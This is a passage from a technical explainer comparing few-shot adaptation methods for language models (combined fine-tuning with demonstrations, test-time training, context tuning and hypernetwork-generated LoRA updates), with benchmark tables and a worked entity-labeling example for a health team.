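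5. Move on to the next sentence. After the tenth, keep the final parameters.
6. To label a new sentence, put five of the labelled sentences in the prompt again.

A training sequence with three demonstrations might look like this. Only the words in bold count towards the loss.

> Text: Cancer is a leading cause of death worldwide. Entities: **Cancer is disease**
>
> Text: The laboratory found hepatitis B virus in two samples. Entities: **hepatitis B virus is virus**
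>
> Text: The clinic will reopen on Monday. Entities: **none**
>
> Text: SARS-CoV-2 causes COVID-19. Entities: **SARS-CoV-2 is virus; COVID-19 is disease**

With k demonstrations, the loss for one sequence is

L(θ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁, xᵢ; θ),

where i runs from 1 to k + 1. The model can use only the text before each answer, so it practises on the first sentence with no demonstrations, on the second with one, and so on. Drawing new demonstrations also gives the model many different sequences from the same few labels. Ten sentences can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, although these are much less useful than the same number of new examples.

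The 9-billion-parameter model reached almost the same accuracy when Bornschein and colleagues drew shuffled training sequences from all the examples instead of using the prequential order.

### What the combination adds

The table shows average accuracy for three sizes of Gemma-2 on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Most tasks had 150 examples available for training, and a few had fewer.

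| Method | 2B, 30 examples | 9B, 30 examples | 27B, 30 examples | 2B, about 150 | 9B, about 150 | 27B, about 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 27.3% | 52.8% | 62.6% | 50.7% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Prompting | 37.2% | 57.1% | 64.6% | 37.6% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| Combined tuning | 55.3% | 68.7% | 72.3% | 67.5% | 78.7% | 81.8% |

Prompting beat fine-tuning at every model size with 30 examples, but fine-tuning was ahead by 8 to 13 points with about 150. Fine-tuning improved with the additional examples and prompting did not, even though the researchers tried up to 100 demonstrations and reported the best result. Two studies of the same models and tasks could therefore reach opposite conclusions by using different numbers of examples.

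Whether fine-tuning or prompting scores higher at 30 examples also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. LoRA raised the fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model's score to 59.1%, two points above prompting. At 27 billion parameters, the gap between the two methods is also only two points, about the size of the uncertainty in each score. These results don't establish a number of examples below which prompting is always better.

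Combined tuning beat both methods in every column. With 30 examples, it led the better of the two by 18 points for the smallest model and 8 for the largest. The tuned 27-billion-parameter model scored 72.3% with 30 examples, about the same as prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro at 72.8%. With about 150 examples, it beat Gemini by 81.8% to 76.6%.

So a model fine-tuned on one task can still benefit from demonstrations of that task. This doesn't refute the generalisation-specialisation trade-off, because Bornschein and colleagues didn't test the tuned models on other tasks.

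Part of the benefit probably comes from showing the model what an answer should look like. On eight of the tasks, the first demonstration produced most of the improvement. Adding more, up to about five, gave small further gains, and beyond that accuracy levelled off or fell. The main experiments had no added instructions, so the ordinary fine-tuned model received only the question. A clear instruction might have given it some of the same help. The researchers tried instructions only on the task with flipped answers, where the instructions helped both kinds of tuning.

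### Results closer to few-shot classification

Bornschein and colleagues also used the 11 classification tasks from the symbol-tuning study, with 50 to 100 labelled examples each.

| Method | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 77.7% | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| Prompting | 74.9% | 82.1% | 82.5% |
| Combined tuning | 84.3% | 85.1% | 86.4% |

The gains here are smaller, at 3 to 7 points over the better of the other two methods. Still, the 2-billion-parameter model with combined tuning did about as well as the 540-billion-parameter symbol-tuned Flan-PaLM, which had scored 84.4%. The comparison is uneven because the small model was trained on each task, while Flan-PaLM was given only four examples per label. The small model's score may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose its settings partly by its accuracy on the same examples they used to report the result.

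On the parity task, fine-tuning alone needed about 100 examples to label every string correctly, while the combination needed about 30. But tuning of either kind slightly worsened translation from Kurdish and Bemba into English. Bornschein and colleagues suggest that the model already translated into English well, and that so few examples could only harm this ability.

They also tested the method on small Qwen3 models. On a task about sports, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with combined tuning scored 58%, while a prompted 30-billion-parameter model scored about 47%. But the task has yes-or-no answers, so the large model did no better than random guessing and the small one did only a little better.

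### The cost of training and long prompts together

Combined tuning needs a training run, and it also needs demonstrations in every later prompt. Suppose the health team uses five demonstrations and takes ten gradient steps for each of its ten sentences. If all sentences are equally long and training costs three times as much per token as prediction, the computation is equivalent to labelling this many bare sentences:

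training: 45 × 10 × 3 = 1,350

4,000 queries with five demonstrations: 4,000 × 6 = 24,000

The 45 is the total number of sentences in the ten sequences, which grow from one sentence to six. An ordinary fine-tuned model would process only 4,000 sentences for the queries, and prompting with all ten demonstrations would process 44,000. Combined tuning could therefore take less computation than prompting if it works with fewer demonstrations. On the 11 classification tasks, its prompts were usually less than half as long as those for prompting alone. If the five demonstrations stay the same for all queries, the team can also cache them.

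The team can probably do a smaller search for good settings. When Bornschein and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of epochs for every task, the 9-billion-parameter model lost at most one point with combined tuning, compared with 3 to 10 points with ordinary fine-tuning. They chose these shared settings using test scores, so the team might lose more. Their best settings for this model were a learning rate of 0.0002 and ten epochs, which could be a reasonable starting point if the team uses it too.

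### Extraction with large training sets

Combined tuning seems to help much less when labels are plentiful. Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder (2025), in *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling*, tested it on finding and labeling pieces of text. Their training sets had 670 to 21,244 sentences, so this isn't few-shot evidence.

They compared three losses, which differ only in the tokens that count. If tᵢ is a token of the training sequence, the loss is

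L(θ) = −Σ δᵢ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens; θ),

with δᵢ = 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest. One version counts every token, so the model also learns to predict the instruction and the sentences. Another counts only the final answer, which in the example above is the line about SARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19. The last version counts every answer, as Bornschein and colleagues did. Counting every token was consistently worst on the validation data. Counting every answer generally made better use of extra demonstrations than counting only the final one.

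The table gives test micro-F1 for Mistral-7B. The tasks are to extract named entities from news, aspects from arguments about the minimum wage, details such as dates and names from requests to banks and hotels, and semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. For the versions tuned with demonstrations, the loss included every answer.

| Method | News entities (14,041 sentences) | Argument aspects (670) | Request details (2,152) | Semantic roles (21,244) |
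|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, 10 demonstrations | 54.6 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 24.3 |
| Fine-tuned, no demonstrations | 93.3 | 32.7 | 75.0 | 83.9 |
| Fine-tuned with 1 demonstration | 93.5 | 35.7 | 75.6 | 83.9 |
| Fine-tuned with 10 demonstrations | 93.5 | 37.7 | 75.5 | 70.4 |

The large gap between the first row and the others is weak evidence of which method uses examples better, because the prompted model had ten sentences and the tuned models had hundreds or thousands. Among the tuned models, demonstrations added less than one point on news entities and request details but 5 points on the smallest dataset, as one would expect if they help most when labels are scarce. But Gemma-7B's score on that dataset fell from 35.9 to 33.3 with ten demonstrations, so the benefit isn't reliable.

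Ten demonstrations also lowered Mistral's score on semantic roles by more than 13 points. This task has 27 labels and a long instruction, and Dukić and colleagues attribute the drop to the length of the prompt. In one test, removing the instruction improved the results with ten demonstrations. A team that tries combined tuning on many label types should therefore compare one, five and ten demonstrations before choosing the longest prompt.

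### Training when the task arrives

Test-time training uses the demonstrations in a prompt to temporarily change the model before it answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that closely resembles combined tuning. Given ten labelled sentences, this method would hide the answer to one, put the other nine before it as demonstrations, and train a LoRA update to produce the answers. It would repeat this for each sentence and with the demonstrations in different orders. The model would then label new sentences with all ten labelled ones in its prompt, and the team could discard the update afterwards.

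The researchers tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on BIG-Bench Hard, using ten examples per task.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Test-time training | 57.8% |
| Test-time training, with one fixed prompt instead of reordered ones | 55.7% |
| Test-time training, with the loss only on the hidden answer | 54.4% |
| Training on each example separately | 51.5% |
| Prompting | 50.5% |
| No examples | 40.9% |

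Training on separate examples improved on prompting by only one point, while training with demonstrations improved on it by seven. This is good independent evidence for combined tuning, since it comes from another model family and even fewer examples. With combined tuning, 12 of the 27 tasks improved by at least 2 points and two got worse by at least 2. Accuracy at evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

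The method became known mainly for its results on ARC, a set of visual puzzles with a few solved examples each. It raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on 400 puzzles from 18.3% to 47.1%. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, scored 82.8% on the same puzzles. The method's gains relied on rotating, flipping and recolouring the puzzles to make more training data, and there is no equally safe way to alter a medical sentence.

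*Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (2025) supports the idea with theory, though for transformers with a single, simplified layer.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, found a way to do something similar without changing the model's parameters. Both methods minimise

−Σ log p(yᵢ | C₋ᵢ, xᵢ; θ),

where C₋ᵢ contains the demonstrations other than example i. Test-time training adjusts θ. Context tuning starts from the keys and values that the model computes for the demonstrations, which are the same results that a prompt cache stores, and adjusts those numbers by gradient descent. It hides each example's own keys and values while training on that example, because otherwise the model could simply copy the answer.

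Context tuning did better than prompting and ordinary prompt tuning on several collections of language and reasoning tasks, and it was competitive with test-time training. Using it after test-time training improved results further. Context tuning also takes less compute to train. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly doubles the compute for one pass of context tuning but roughly quadruples it for test-time training, because test-time training reprocesses all the other demonstrations for each example.

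The results suggest that ordinary prompt tuning does badly with few examples partly because it starts from a poor point. It usually starts from vectors unrelated to the demonstrations, so it has to learn everything from the gradient steps.

### Generating the weights from a prompt

A hypernetwork is a network that produces the weights of another network. Researchers can train one to produce a LoRA update for a language model from a set of demonstrations. Training the hypernetwork takes a long time, but afterwards it produces each new update in one forward pass over the demonstrations, without gradient steps.

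*Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple design. An encoder summarises the text as a vector h, and learned matrices turn h into the two parts of a LoRA update:

A = tanh(W_A h), B = tanh(W_B h)

Tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1. The system then arranges the values into matrices and scales BA down before adding it to the model. If h has 1,000 numbers, W_A and W_B together need about 33 million weights to produce a rank-4 update for a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, so hypernetwork design is largely about limiting size.

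Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adapter*, tested a different design on learning from demonstrations. Their generator has about 500 million parameters and produces updates for 7-billion-parameter models. It learned from ordinary web text, by writing updates that helped the model to reproduce a passage or continue it, and then from a mixture of tasks that included in-context learning. Its calculation rests on a sum over the tokens of the context:

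S = A₂ (Σ hₘhₘᵀ) B₁

Here hₘ is the model's internal vector for token m, and A₂ and B₁ are learned matrices. The system rescales S and multiplies it by two more learned matrices to get the update. Since S is a sum, the generator can include another demonstration by adding its contribution to S, without storing the earlier demonstrations.

On 26 tasks from the *MetaICL* collection, the adapted model averaged 44.9% and beat in-context learning with the original model. But the much smaller GPT-2 Large had reached 49.1 on the collection's 26 small datasets after meta-training, although the two studies may not have measured performance in exactly the same way.

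Hypernetworks have developed quickly in 2026, but mostly for other purposes. *SHINE* (2026) and *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) turn a context into a LoRA update so that the model can answer questions without the context in its prompt. *LatentSkill* (2026) does this with written descriptions of an agent's skills, and *vSFT* (2026) with a supervisor's comments on an agent's work. There seems to be little recent evidence on whether a generated update can match fine-tuning on five examples of a new entity type.

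Storing many texts in a model's weights may also be harder than storing one. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes models meta-trained so that a gradient update on a passage has the same effect as putting the passage in the prompt. These models did substantially worse when they had to retain several passages at once, but still did better than the original model.

### Adding a label type to each system

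These methods differ in how quickly they can handle a new label type. Suppose the agency adds a "symptom" label, with five labelled sentences, after the team has set up its system for diseases and viruses.

| Method | What the team does | Can it label symptoms at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-training, then prompting | Adds the type and its sentences to the prompt | Yes |
| Combined tuning | Trains again on all three types | Not reliably |
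| Test-time training | Trains a new temporary update from the original model | After a short training run |
| Context tuning | Computes and tunes the stored keys and values again | After a short training run |
| Generated weights | Runs the demonstrations through the hypernetwork | Yes, after one pass |

A meta-trained model or a hypernetwork can answer quickly and accept any label type, but how well it performs depends on how much the new task resembles its training tasks.

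With combined tuning, the team could try adding symptom demonstrations to the prompt without retraining. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gained little from demonstrations, but they had trained those models without any. A model tuned with demonstrations may use new ones better, or it may have learned to extract only diseases and viruses. The team can check by comparing the tuned and original models' scores on held-out sentences, using the same symptom prompt. If the tuned model scores lower, the team could replace some type names with numbered placeholders during tuning, as MetaNER's training did.
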